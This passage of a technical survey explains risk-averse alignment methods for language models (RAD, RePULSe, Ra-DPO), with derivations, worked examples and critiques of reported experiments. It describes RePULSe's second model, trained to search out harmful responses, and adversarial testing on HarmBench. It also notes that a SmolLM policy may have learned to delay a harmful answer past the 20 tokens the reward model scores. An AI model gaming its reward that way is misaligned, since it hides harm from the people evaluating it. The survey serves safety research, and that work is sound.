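If the weights never decrease towards the harmful end, ρ is a spectral risk measure. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the worst share α gives CVaR. Chittepu and colleagues trained versions of RAD with five spectral risk measures besides the mean:

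| Version | Weight at quantile q | Share of total weight on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (the mean) | 1 | 10% |
| Wang | Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + 0.7), rescaled | 14% |
| Linear | 2q | 19% |
| Power | 3q² | 27% |
| Exponential | 3e^(3q) / (e³ − 1) | 27% |
| CVaR | 10 above q = 0.9, otherwise 0 | 100% |

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The CVaR version uses α = 0.1, written as 0.9 in the paper, where levels are counted from the harmless end. A seventh version approximates VaR with a bell curve centred on q = 0.9. Its weight falls again in the worst part of the tail, so it isn't a spectral risk measure.

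### Testing the guarantee

RAD requires a minimum total improvement but still allows a policy to get worse at some quantiles. Suppose the reference policy always has a cost of 0 and κ is 10, the value in the experiments. A new policy has a cost of −20 on 60% of responses and +10 on the other 40%. Its unweighted gap is 0.6 × 20 = 12, which is above κ, so the policy passes even though the worst 40% of its responses are more harmful than the reference policy's.

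Putting all the weight on the worst 40% catches this. The new policy is worse everywhere in that range, so the gap is 0 and the policy fails. But the same problem can occur within the tail. Another policy might have a cost of −20 on 96% of responses and +50 on the last 4%. Most of its worst tenth would be better than before, but the rest would be much worse. The CVaR-weighted gap at α = 0.1 is 12, so this policy passes even though its CVaR has risen from 0 to 8.

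| New policy's costs | Weights | Gap | Reverse gap | Change in the risk measure | Gap of at least 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (60%), +10 (40%) | Equal | 12 | 4 | −8 | Yes |
| −20 (60%), +10 (40%) | Worst 40% | 0 | 10 | +10 | No |
| −20 (96%), +50 (4%) | Worst 10% | 12 | 20 | +8 | Yes |

Chittepu and colleagues state the condition under which the guarantee holds. The new policy's risk is at most

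ρ(reference) − κ + reverse gap

so the promised improvement of κ is certain only if the reverse gap is zero. They write that the reverse gap shrinks during training and typically approaches zero, but their tables report only the gap minus the reverse gap.

RAD's requirement is weaker than a direct limit on the same risk measure. The gap is at least as large as the drop in risk, so any policy that lowers the risk by 10 points passes RAD's test, but some policies pass with a smaller drop. In the table's first row, the mean cost drops by only 8, so Safe RLHF with a limit of −10 would reject a policy that uniform RAD accepts.

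A developer could rule out such cases by also capping the reverse gap, or by setting separate targets for different quantiles. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach with Quantile-Guided Alignment, which lets users specify the improvement they want at any quantile of the reward distribution.

### Turning the gap into a training signal

The gap depends on sorted lists of costs, and training requires computing how it changes when the policy changes. RAD does this by treating the comparison as an optimal transport problem. It matches each of the new policy's costs with one of the reference policy's so that the total charge is as low as possible. The charge for a pair is zero if the new policy's cost is higher, and otherwise it is the difference between the two costs. Matching the costs in sorted order, lowest with lowest and so on, gives the lowest total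 charge, and the average charge of this matching equals the gap. In the example above, the pairs are (−4, −2), (1, 3) and (9, 6).

A tiny change in one cost can abruptly change the best matching, which makes the gradient jump. RAD therefore lets each cost spread over several partners and adds a small bonus for spreading. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this smoothed problem in a few steps:

1. Calculate the charge C for every possible pair.
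2. Replace each charge with exp(−C/χ), where χ sets the amount of smoothing.
3. Rescale the rows of the resulting table, then the columns, until every cost has its correct share of the total.

Chittepu and colleagues set χ to 0.01. When costs are several points apart, smoothing this slight should give almost the same result as sorting both lists and comparing them entry by entry.

The policy gradient then adds a bonus to each response's regularised reward. The bonus increases for every quantile at or above the response's own cost where the new policy has a lower cost than the reference policy. With equal weights and three costs, each such quantile adds λ/3. The response with a cost of −4 gets 2λ/3, the one with a cost of 1 gets λ/3, and the one with a cost of 9 gets nothing. As in Safe RLHF, λ rises while the policy misses its target and falls once the target is met.

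If the 9 had been 90, the bonuses would be the same, because they depend on how a response ranks among the others, not on how harmful it is. This comes from an approximation in the derivation. The exact gradient of a quantile includes a factor of one over the probability density of costs at that point, which Chittepu and colleagues leave out because the density is unknown. For a single quantile, the omission changes only the size of the step, but in a sum over many quantiles it changes their relative importance. The omitted factor is largest where costs are sparse, as at the far end of the tail, so the approximation gives the most extreme responses less influence than the spectral risk measure would.

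Safe RLHF would subtract 90λ instead of 9λ in this example. Its update is therefore more sensitive than RAD's to the severity of a failure, even though Safe RLHF limits only average harm. One advantage of ignoring severity is that a single wildly wrong score from the cost model can't dominate an update.

Like RA-RLHF, RAD uses a pooled tail, but it generates two responses to each prompt and uses the score of one as the baseline for the other. If both responses to a hostile prompt are equally bad, that prompt therefore doesn't distort the update.

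### Experiments with Qwen2.5-3B

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about 3 billion parameters, on the Alpaca instructions and used the result as both the starting point and the reference policy. They trained the reward and cost models on *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The starting model's average cost was about 0, so they compared RAD at κ = 10 with Safe RLHF at a limit of −10. Both methods used β = 0.1.

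The cost model classified 55% of the starting model's responses to the test prompts as safe, compared with 93% of Safe RLHF's responses. The table gives the results for RAD. The last two columns compare each version of RAD with Safe RLHF, and positive numbers mean RAD had the lower cost. Figures after ± are standard deviations over three random seeds.

| RAD version | Safe responses | Difference in average cost | Difference in the version's own risk measure |
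|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% ± 5 | +7.92 ± 11.23 | +7.92 ± 11.23 |
| VaR | 88% ± 10 | −66.06 ± 46.66 | −2.95 ± 10.93 |
| CVaR | 97% ± 0 | −12.54 ± 2.80 | +56.61 ± 10.39 |
| Linear | 94% ± 3 | −7.33 ± 7.63 | −0.49 ± 11.59 |
| Wang | 96% ± 0 | +5.74 ± 5.00 | +27.91 ± 14.99 |
| Power | 96% ± 1 | −3.50 ± 6.34 | +9.45 ± 8.67 |
| Exponential | 96% ± 1 | +8.18 ± 11.04 | +22.16 ± 10.04 |

The CVaR version has the best safety result. It reduces the share of unsafe responses from 7% to 3%, and its CVaR is better than Safe RLHF's by more than nine standard errors. As intended, the weighting made the worst responses less harmful while allowing ordinary ones to be slightly more harmful. The average cost is higher than Safe RLHF's, so the improvement did not come from penalising all harm more strongly.

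The differences are not in points of cost. Chittepu and colleagues did not normalise the weights, so numbers in the last column can be compared only with others that use the same weighting. For example, the Wang version's weighted difference from the starting model is 432.69, about three times that of any other version, mostly because the Wang weights in the paper add up to about 2.85 instead of 1. The unweighted differences also seem to be sums over many quantiles. Safe RLHF's average cost is 138.51 better than the starting model's on this scale, although its limit called for a reduction of only 10.

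Comparing the reductions as ratios avoids the problem. The CVaR version reduced average cost by 126.84, about 92% of Safe RLHF's reduction of 138.51. It reduced CVaR by 139.83, about 1.7 times Safe RLHF's reduction of roughly 83. All seven versions also had lower average and weighted costs than the starting model, even though the constraint would have allowed a policy to get worse on its own measure.

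Among the other weightings, the exponential and Wang versions have lower weighted costs than Safe RLHF, by three to four standard errors. The differences for the uniform, linear and power versions are small enough to be due to chance.

In reward-model comparisons with Safe RLHF, the CVaR, VaR and linear versions won less often on helpfulness, while the other four were about as helpful as Safe RLHF. Every version was more helpful than the starting model. When the CVaR version's response was less helpful than the starting model's, it was still safe 92% of the time, compared with 61% for Safe RLHF. The CVaR version's less helpful answers may often be refusals or cautious replies.

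Part of the gain could come from differences in the training algorithm. Safe RLHF used PPO with a critic, whereas RAD used REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, with the second response as its baseline. The uniform version uses RAD's algorithm without emphasising the tail, and its results are close to Safe RLHF's, which suggests that most of the CVaR version's advantage comes from the weights. But there were only three seeds, and the uniform version's share of safe responses varied by 5 points between them.

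The cost model that guided training was also used to classify responses as safe or unsafe. Its zero point is also in doubt. Chittepu and colleagues write that they followed Safe RLHF's procedure, but also that they trained both scoring models with the standard Bradley–Terry objective, which uses only rankings. If they left out the safety labels, a cost of 0 has no fixed meaning, and neither do the percentages of safe responses.

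### HarmBench

HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts for testing whether models refuse harmful requests, provides a more independent test because Chittepu and colleagues had not used any of its data for training or for choosing models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged which response in each pair was less harmful. The table shows how the RAD versions did against Safe RLHF.

| RAD version | Wins | Ties | Losses |
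|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 38.0% ± 6.9 | 22.2% ± 15.0 | 39.8% ± 8.4 |
| VaR | 39.6% ± 10.6 | 28.6% ± 16.8 | 31.8% ± 9.7 |
| CVaR | 28.6% ± 7.8 | 46.5% ± 2.1 | 24.9% ± 6.6 |
| Linear | 34.2% ± 2.8 | 37.0% ± 12.8 | 28.9% ± 13.4 |
| Wang | 24.7% ± 1.7 | 49.7% ± 7.4 | 25.5% ± 8.1 |
| Power | 30.4% ± 2.0 | 48.9% ± 1.1 | 20.7% ± 2.7 |
| Exponential | 28.0% ± 6.1 | 52.2% ± 7.0 | 19.9% ± 2.2 |

The CVaR version's large advantage mostly disappears here. It wins 28.6% of comparisons and loses 24.9%, and nearly half are ties. The difference between wins and losses is well within the variation between seeds. The power version has the clearest lead, at almost 10 points, and the exponential version is about 8 points ahead. Both give extra weight to the tail without ignoring the other responses, which might help on unfamiliar prompts, but seven versions with three seeds each are too few to establish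 this.

All the methods did well against the starting model. The CVaR version won 72.9% of comparisons and lost 11.4%, while Safe RLHF won 68.1% and lost 11.5%. Training against a cost model therefore accounts for most of the improvement on HarmBench, and the choice between an average limit and a tail-weighted one accounts for much less.

The VaR version is the least reliable. On the *BeaverTails* prompts, it produced fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF on average, its results varied by 10 points between seeds, and it had by far the highest average cost of the seven versions. On HarmBench, it won more often than it lost, but the difference was again within the variation between seeds. Its poor results are somewhat surprising, because the bell curve is wide. If the stated bandwidth of 0.1 is the curve's standard deviation, about 40% of the weight falls on the worst tenth of responses, more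 than in the power or exponential version, so neglect of the tail can't be the whole explanation. The curve gives almost no weight to the safer half of responses, which may explain the high average cost, but the CVaR version gives that half no weight at all and still had stable results.

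## RePULSe: searching for bad outputs and lowering their probability

RA-RLHF, risk-conditioned RLHF and RAD all learn from responses that the policy generates, so they can correct a bad response only after the policy has produced it, which happens less often as training improves the policy. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePULSe (Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences) to address this problem. RePULSe trains a second language model to generate responses that the policy should avoid, then lowers their probability under the policy.

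### Why bad samples run out

A failure that occurs once in ten thousand responses has a 1.3% chance of appearing in a batch of 128. On average, it takes about 79 batches to appear. RA-RLHF's training run on film reviews had 194 batches of this size, so it would have contained two or three such failures. If training then made the failure ten times rarer, the average wait would grow to about 780 batches.

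Training can make a response less likely even if that response is never sampled. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of good responses lowers the total probability of the rest, and training against one insult may also make similar ones less likely. But these effects are indirect, and they aren't guaranteed to lower the probability of a particular bad response.

A simplified calculation shows how much the shortage of bad samples slows training. Suppose a prompt has one bad response, which has a small probability p and scores Δ points below all the others, and the model's only adjustable number is a logit that controls p. An ordinary policy gradient lowers this logit by an average of about pΔ times the learning rate per update, because only a share p of the samples are bad. Reducing p from 0.1% to 0.01% therefore takes about ten times as many updates as reducing it from 1%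 to 0.1%. If every update included the bad response with the same weight, the logit would fall at a constant rate, and each tenfold reduction would take about the same number of updates.

### Where to search

RePULSe first defines the distribution that the second model should learn to sample from:

σ(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(−βₛ r(x, y))

This target distribution favours low-reward responses that the current policy is still fairly likely to give. The parameter βₛ sets how strongly it favours low rewards. Zhao and colleagues write this parameter as β, but here the subscript s, for "search", distinguishes it from the KL weight β.

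The table shows the target for a prompt with three possible responses.

| Response | Reward | Probability under the policy | Under the target, βₛ = 1 | Under the target, βₛ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 90% | 24% | 0.01% |
| Mediocre | 0 | 9.99% | 54% | 0.6% |
| Harmful | −6 | 0.01% | 22% | 99.4% |

At βₛ = 2, a response that the policy gives once in ten thousand samples makes up almost the whole target. Zhao and colleagues generally got their best results with values between 5 and 30, so their targets concentrate even more heavily on the lowest-reward responses.

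RePULSe uses a separate target for each prompt, so arbitrary offsets between prompts don't affect it as they do a pooled tail. But every prompt has a lowest-scoring response, even if that response is harmless. If the harmful response were removed from the table, the target at βₛ = 2 would put 98% of its probability on the mediocre one, and RePULSe would train against that instead.

A target that includes only responses below a fixed reward threshold would avoid this. Zhao and colleagues tried such a target briefly, and it did worse. They suspect it gives the second model too little guidance. It provides no signal if none of the samples falls below the threshold, and it doesn't distinguish between bad responses and the worst ones. A target based on the fixed reference policy instead of the current one also did worse in limited tests.

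### Training the second model

The second model, q, is a complete language model that can start as a copy of the policy. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and have q write several responses to each.
2. Score the responses and give each one an importance weight proportional to π(y | x) · exp(−βₛ r(x, y)) / q(y | x), scaled so that the weights for each prompt sum to 1.
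3. Use the weighted responses to move q closer to the target.
4. Have the policy write its own responses and compute an ordinary policy gradient from them.
5. Update the policy with this gradient, and at the same time lower the probability of q's responses in proportion to their weights.

The weights correct for differences between q and the target. Suppose q gives the harmful response in the table 60% of the time, the mediocre one 30% and the good one 10%, and βₛ is 2. If five samples from q contain one harmful and four mediocre responses, the harmful one gets about 95% of the weight. If they contain four mediocre responses and one good one, the mediocre ones share more than 98%, so when the search finds no harmful response, the model is still trained against text that is only mediocre.

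Scaling the weights to sum to 1 limits how much one extreme weight can distort an update, but it biases the estimate. With only four or five responses per prompt, as in the larger experiments, one response will often get nearly all the weight.

Zhao and colleagues want q to find many kinds of failure, so RePULSe minimises KL(σ ‖ q), which averages over the target σ, rather than KL(q ‖ σ), which averages over what q writes. Suppose that half of the target consists of insults and half of dangerous instructions, but q writes insults almost every time and instructions only once in a million responses. KL(q ‖ σ) is only 0.69, because q's insults are all in the target. KL(σ ‖ q) is 6.2, because q almost never produces half of the target. A chatbot may need only one good way of answering, but a search that finds only insults would leave the dangerous instructions uncorrected.

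The training procedure for q comes from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024), which used related techniques to sample undesirable outputs from a pretrained model. The procedure compares each response's weight under the target with its weight under q's current distribution, and makes the response more likely only if the first is larger. A simpler procedure without this comparison has the same average update, but it led to a worse trade-off between reward and bad outputs in the larger experiments. If all of q's responses to a prompt were identical, the simpler procedure made that response even more likely, so q could get stuck repeating it. With the comparison, the two weights are equal in this case, so q doesn't change.

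*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses importance sampling from an unsafe second model, but to estimate how often harmful outputs occur rather than to train against them.

### Lowering the probability of what the search finds

The policy moves in the direction

∇E[G(x, y)] − ω · E_σ[∇ log π(y | x)]

where G is the regularised reward and E_σ is an average over responses from the target. The first term is ordinary RLHF. The second makes the responses that the search finds less likely, and ω sets its strength. (The paper calls this weight α, but it has nothing to do with the risk level.) Zhao and colleagues tried values of ω from 0.003 to 1 and usually got the best results between 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values lowered the average too much, and smaller ones left too many bad outputs.

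The second term is closely related to entropic risk. Differentiating that measure with λ = βₛ gives −(1/βₛ) · E_σ[∇ log π(y | x)], so with a perfect search, RePULSe maximises

average regularised reward + ωβₛ × (entropic risk of the reward, for each prompt, averaged over prompts)

At ω = 0.1 and βₛ = 10, the two parts have equal weight. RePULSe is thus a risk-averse method with a per-prompt tail, though it has no cutoff at a share α. The second model only makes the second term easier to estimate when bad responses are rare, without changing the objective.

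Zhao and colleagues first planned to apply an ordinary policy gradient to the low-reward samples, with the samples' average reward as the baseline. This worked poorly because training made the less bad responses more likely, as with the CVaR shortcut that Tamar and colleagues had warned about, and the policy quickly learned to give low-reward responses. RA-RLHF takes a similar shortcut without such a collapse, perhaps because it trains on full batches at first and keeps a much larger share of responses. Zhao and colleagues got better results by raising the baseline. They found that this amounts to adding a term that lowers the probability of every sample, so they used that term alone.

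Changing ω gradually during training gave no benefit. In a small test, the final policy depended almost entirely on the final value of ω. This fits the idea that introducing risk aversion slowly matters less for language models than for maze-solving agents.

### A test with exact probabilities

The first experiment is small enough to calculate the probability of a bad output exactly. The policy is DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, and it adds at most two tokens to a single prompt, "This man is a". A toxicity classifier provides the reward. An output counts as bad if it contains any token from a short list of mostly swear words.

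Zhao and colleagues calculate the total probability by first adding the probabilities of each listed word as the first token. Then, for each of the roughly 50,000 other first tokens, they add the probability of that token followed by a listed word. The calculation has no sampling error and does not use the classifier that provides the reward.

The baselines were two standard methods, PPO and RLOO. RLOO is a simple policy gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Both baselines quickly lowered the probability of bad outputs at the start of training, then made little further progress. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling throughout training and ended much lower. All the methods reached nearly the same average reward.

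This matches the simplified calculation's prediction and is the clearest evidence that a shortage of bad samples limits ordinary training. But the policy itself was useless. Without a KL penalty, it typically completed the prompt with "member member" or "contributor contributor", which the classifier rates as harmless. The second model typically kept the first word and replaced the second with a vulgar one, so it had learned to search near the policy's own outputs.

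Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with a KL weight of 10 and three random seeds, and the models produced sensible phrases such as "college professor". RePULSe still made bad outputs less likely than RLOO did with a reward that penalises low scores more heavily, at a similar average return (the reward minus the KL penalty). KL weights of 0.1 and 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty.

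### Experiments with instruction-tuned models

Two larger experiments used small chat models and 20,000 training prompts, a mixture of ordinary requests and prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

| | SmolLM experiment | Llama experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Maximum response length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
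| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Reward below which an output is bad | −5 | −7 |
| KL weight, β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Prompts per batch × responses to each | 50 × 5 | 20 × 4 |
| Test prompts × responses to each | 10,000 × 5 | 2,500 × 4 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 5 |

Zhao and colleagues chose the thresholds for bad outputs by reading responses. They set the thresholds low enough that most responses below them were egregiously bad, so some milder failures don't count as bad outputs.

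The paper compares RePULSe with four kinds of baseline: PPO, RLOO, RLOO with a transformed reward, and a version of RePULSe that uses the policy itself to search for bad outputs. The transformed reward subtracts an extra penalty that grows exponentially as the score falls.

Each method has several settings, and pushing harder against bad outputs tends to lower the average return. Zhao and colleagues therefore plot average return against the probability of a bad output, without a table of values. Each point has 95% confidence intervals for both quantities. They computed the intervals by resampling the results 5,000 times, because the probabilities are close to zero and their distribution is skewed. For each family of methods, they drew the Pareto frontier, a line through the settings that no other setting beats on both measures.

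| Comparison | SmolLM experiment | Llama experiment |
|---|---|---|
| RePULSe with half as many policy updates as the baselines | Better frontier where bad outputs are rarest | Better frontier |
| All methods with the same number of policy updates | Clearly better frontier | Clearly better frontier |
| CVaR in place of the probability of a bad output | Better frontier at higher βₛ | Better frontier |

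PPO and RLOO performed about equally well. In the SmolLM experiment, RePULSe had an advantage only in the settings with the fewest bad outputs, so a developer who could accept a somewhat higher failure rate would gain little from the second model.

The version without a second model is the most informative baseline. In expectation, it has the same objective as RePULSe for the same ω and βₛ, but it has to find bad responses among the policy's own samples. RePULSe's better frontier therefore suggests that the search itself helps. The comparison with ordinary RLHF is harder to interpret, especially for Llama. Suppose one response scores 10 points below another. With a KL weight of β, the best policy for ordinary RLHF makes the ratio of the worse response's probability to the better one's exp(10/β) times smaller than it is under the reference policy. In the Llama experiment, β = 2 and this factor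 is only about 150, so ordinary RLHF would leave some bad outputs in place even with unlimited samples, because the KL penalty for removing them would outweigh the gain in reward. In the SmolLM experiment, β = 0.2 and the factor is about 5 × 10²¹, so the shortage of samples matters much more.

The CVaR results use risk levels of 0.0001 for SmolLM and 0.003 for Llama, far smaller than those in the experiments on RA-RLHF, risk-conditioned RLHF or RAD. Zhao and colleagues chose these levels so that rewards in the tail would be similar to those of the bad outputs, which suggests failure rates of roughly one in ten thousand for SmolLM and three in a thousand for Llama. The tail contains five of the 50,000 test responses for each SmolLM seed, or 50 across all ten seeds. For Llama, it contains 30 of 10,000 per seed, or 150 in total. These samples are small, but the experiments measure rare failures,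 which the RA-RLHF experiments did not.

Zhao and colleagues did not test RA-RLHF, but they describe it as similar to their baseline that uses no second model, since both train on the policy's own worst samples. The two are only loosely similar, because RA-RLHF compares responses across prompts and still keeps at least a fifth of them at the end of training.

In one printed example, the SmolLM policy is asked how to steal a friend's car. It begins "As a conversational AI, I don't have personal experiences or emotions, but" and then reaches its limit of 20 tokens. This text isn't harmful, but the continuation could be. The policy may have learned only to delay its answer past the 20 tokens that the reward model scores. The Llama examples are more convincing, because with 100 tokens the policy clearly refuses to help steal cryptocurrency and offers information about legitimate uses instead.

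Both policies still answer the harmless prompts shown, such as a question about using a plunger. The second model's answers to these prompts are mostly clumsy or nonsensical, and it is unclear how much the policy gains from training against such answers. A large loss of quality on harmless prompts would show up in the average return, but the paper does not report separate results for them.

### Resistance to attacks

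Zhao and colleagues also tested the trained policies with a standard automated attack on ten held-out prompts. They generated 1,000 responses to each attacked prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one fell below the threshold for a bad output. This measure is strict, since a policy that gave a bad response once in a thousand samples would still fail on about 63% of prompts.

In the SmolLM experiment, RePULSe had a better trade-off between average return and attack success than the baselines. For Llama, it improved robustness at higher values of ω. This is encouraging because RePULSe searches for bad responses to existing prompts and doesn't train on attacks of this kind. But the test used the same ten prompts for every seed, so the confidence intervals do not measure how much the results would vary with other prompts. Zhao and colleagues claim only "some benefit" to robustness.

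### The price of a second model

Each RePULSe update needs one set of responses from the policy and another from the second model, and takes about twice as much computation as a baseline update. To make the main comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe went through the training prompts twice and the baselines four times. With the batch sizes above, RePULSe made about 800 policy updates for SmolLM and 2,000 for Llama, while the baselines made about 1,600 and 4,000.

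Making half as many updates did little harm to RePULSe because the policies were already close to convergence. Training the baselines for four passes instead of two improved their frontiers only modestly. Zhao and colleagues had chosen fairly high KL weights so that training would nearly converge with limited compute. At Llama's weight of 2, a response that becomes ten times as likely loses 4.6 points of reward, almost a quarter of the usual range.

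With lower KL weights, training takes longer to converge, and ordinary training did better than RePULSe for the same amount of computation. RePULSe could still beat baselines that had the same number of updates, but it was far behind baselines that had twice as many. Zhao and colleagues expect RePULSe to come out ahead again if training continues for long enough, as it did in the DistilGPT2 test without any KL penalty, but they lacked the computing power to check this with the chat models. On present evidence, RePULSe is worth considering late in training, when further ordinary updates bring little improvement.

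The second model is also a hazard, since it is trained to write harmful text. If someone stole or leaked a highly capable one, whoever obtained it would have a model specialised in bad responses. Zhao and colleagues reply that anyone could already get a similar model by running ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward's sign reversed, and that the second model generally produces fewer bad outputs as the policy improves.

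Searching becomes harder as the starting model becomes safer. If the second model starts as a copy of a policy that fails once in ten thousand responses, it will rarely produce that failure at first. It has to learn milder failures first, for example rude replies, then insults, then threats. The exponential target rewards each step because it always favours lower-scoring responses. But if a failure has no milder versions, and the responses most similar to it all score well, the second model gets no signal guiding it towards that failure. Zhao and colleagues expect exploration to become more difficult with larger and better-trained models, and leave improving it to future work.

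## Ra-DPO: risk aversion in training directly from preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts a model's probabilities directly from a fixed set of response pairs, each with one response that people preferred and one that they rejected. Unlike the methods so far, it doesn't generate responses during training or score them with a separate model. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a risk-averse version called Ra-DPO. Its loss applies CVaR or entropic risk to changes in token probabilities, not to scores for harm.

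### From preference pairs to a loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They start from the ordinary RLHF objective, average reward minus a KL penalty. The policy that maximises it is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

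Every policy therefore implies a reward, which is higher for responses that have become more likely. Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, the difference is

u = β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)]

and the loss for the pair is −log σ(u), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Before training, u is 0 and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred response and halving that of the rejected one raises u to 0.139 and lowers the loss to 0.626.

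DPO inherits its focus on average reward from the objective it is derived from. It also learns only from the responses in its dataset. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with RePULSe, which keeps sampling low-reward responses and so trains more often on rare failures. But a developer who already knows of a failure can add it to the dataset as a rejected response, and DPO will then train on it in every pass, however rarely the model produces it. Unknown failures are harder to address, and Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises beyond its data compared with training on an explicit reward model.

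*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced TDPO, which treats each token as a separate decision. It adds a term for how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy at each position. The drift is the average of log[π₀(z)/π(z)] over next tokens z drawn from the reference policy, whereas the usual RLHF penalty averages over the trained policy's tokens. TDPO's term becomes large when the trained policy gives almost no probability to a token that the reference policy sometimes produces. *TGDPO* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports benchmark scores for TDPO that are very close to DPO's.

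### Applying a risk measure at every token

RA-RLHF uses a static risk measure, meaning that it applies the measure once, to the whole return. A nested risk measure works backwards through the response, first summarising the possible last tokens by their risk, then applying the same measure to those summaries at the token before, and so on to the start.

Suppose α is 0.2 and a response has two tokens. The first token is A 20% of the time and B otherwise. After A, the second token leads to a reward of −10 in 20% of cases and 0 otherwise. After B, the reward is always 0.

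A reward of −10 occurs in 4% of responses, so the static CVaR is 0.04 × (−10)/0.2 = −2. For the nested CVaR, the worst fifth of continuations after A all score −10, so A counts as −10 and B as 0. The worst fifth of first tokens are all A, so the nested CVaR is −10. In the reweighting view, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 5 at each token, and so by up to 25 over the two tokens. This limit grows exponentially with response length, and the adversary can make a bad response certain if every token in that response has a probability of at least α.

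Zhang and colleagues describe nested measures as more conservative, but they can also be less conservative. In a second example, A and B are equally likely. After A, the reward is −10 in 10% of cases and +10 in the rest, and after B it is always 0. The worst fifth of cases after A is half −10 and half +10, which averages 0, the same as B, so the nested measure is 0. The worst fifth of all cases, taken together, is a quarter −10 and three quarters 0, which averages −2.5.

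| Example | Mean | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.4 | −2 | −10 |
| Second | 4 | −2.5 | 0 |

Here the nested measure hides a failure that the static one detects.

Nesting is attractive mainly because it lets an algorithm calculate a token's value from the values of the tokens that can follow, so the best choice depends only on the text so far. *RA-PbRL*, a 2024 theoretical paper that supplies one of Ra-DPO's lemmas, studies both nested and static objectives for learning from preferences.

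### Deriving the Ra-DPO loss

Let s be the prompt and the text so far, Q(s, z) the risk-adjusted value of continuing with token z, and Φ the risk measure. As printed, the paper's recursion averages over the next tokens before it applies Φ, which leaves Φ a single number to act on. Its derivation of the loss applies Φ to the next tokens directly, as follows:

1. Define a token's advantage as Q(s, z) − Φ(Q(s, ·)), where Φ covers the next tokens that the reference policy might write. At each position, maximise the average advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy.
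2. Solve for the best policy, as in DPO. This gives Q(s, z) = β log[π(z | s)/π₀(z | s)] + β log Z(s).
3. Write a response's reward as a starting value plus the sum of its tokens' advantages. The starting value depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. Substitute Q into the advantages. Z(s) cancels too, because adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to Φ.

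The result is

loss = −log σ(u − δ), with δ = β D(x, y⁻) − β D(x, y⁺)

D(x, y) = Σₜ Φ( log[π₀(z | sₜ)/π(z | sₜ)] ), with z drawn from π₀

where sₜ is the text before the t-th token of y. Zhang and colleagues call D the sequential risk ratio. If Φ is the mean, D is TDPO's drift term. With any other Φ, D is a sum of separate risk measures, one per position, so the final loss contains no nested calculation.

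Substitution produces −Φ(log[π/π₀]), which the paper rewrites as Φ(log[π₀/π]). The two expressions are equal when Φ is a mean, but when Φ is CVaR they are equal only if it averages the lowest values in the first and the highest in the second. The appendix defines CVaR over the highest values, so D measures the tokens whose probability has fallen most. The appendix's entropic formula uses the opposite sign convention, so taken literally it would emphasise the tokens whose probability has risen most.

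### What the added term penalises

Suppose the reference policy gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training changes them to 94.5%, 5.4% and 0.1%. The values of log[π₀/π] are −0.05, 0.51 and 2.30.

| Risk measure | Drift at this position |
|---|---|
| Mean, as in TDPO | 0.025 |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 0.87 |
| CVaR at α = 0.01 | 2.30 |

At α = 0.01, the penalty depends only on the third token and is about 90 times TDPO's. The loss doesn't distinguish between useful and harmful tokens, so the penalty helps to preserve the model's knowledge if the token begins a useful technical term, but makes the token harder to remove if it is a slur.

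The loss falls when D falls along the rejected response and when D rises along the preferred one, so the first version of the method, Ra-DPO₁, rewards drift at positions in the preferred response. Ra-DPO₂ blocks the gradient from the preferred response, as the second version of TDPO does, and multiplies the added term by a weight γ (α in the paper). Zhang and colleagues made this change to stabilize training.

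This leaves Ra-DPO₂ with a penalty on drift along the rejected response. DPO lowers the probability of that response, and the penalty counteracts this where tokens have lost the most probability. In the derivation, those tokens have the lowest value, so Φ starts as a measure of bad outcomes. But training computes D from the two models' probabilities alone, and D falls when those tokens regain probability.

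### Accuracy and drift in the experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained models on two datasets. They started from a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large for IMDb film reviews, and from Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B for Anthropic HH, a set of 170,000 conversations that each end in a preferred and a rejected response. They had first fine-tuned both Pythia models on the preferred responses.

| Setting | IMDb | Anthropic HH |
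|---|---|---|
| Version | Ra-DPO₁ | Ra-DPO₂ |
| CVaR risk level, α | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 |
| Entropic risk aversion | – | 5, 7, 9 |
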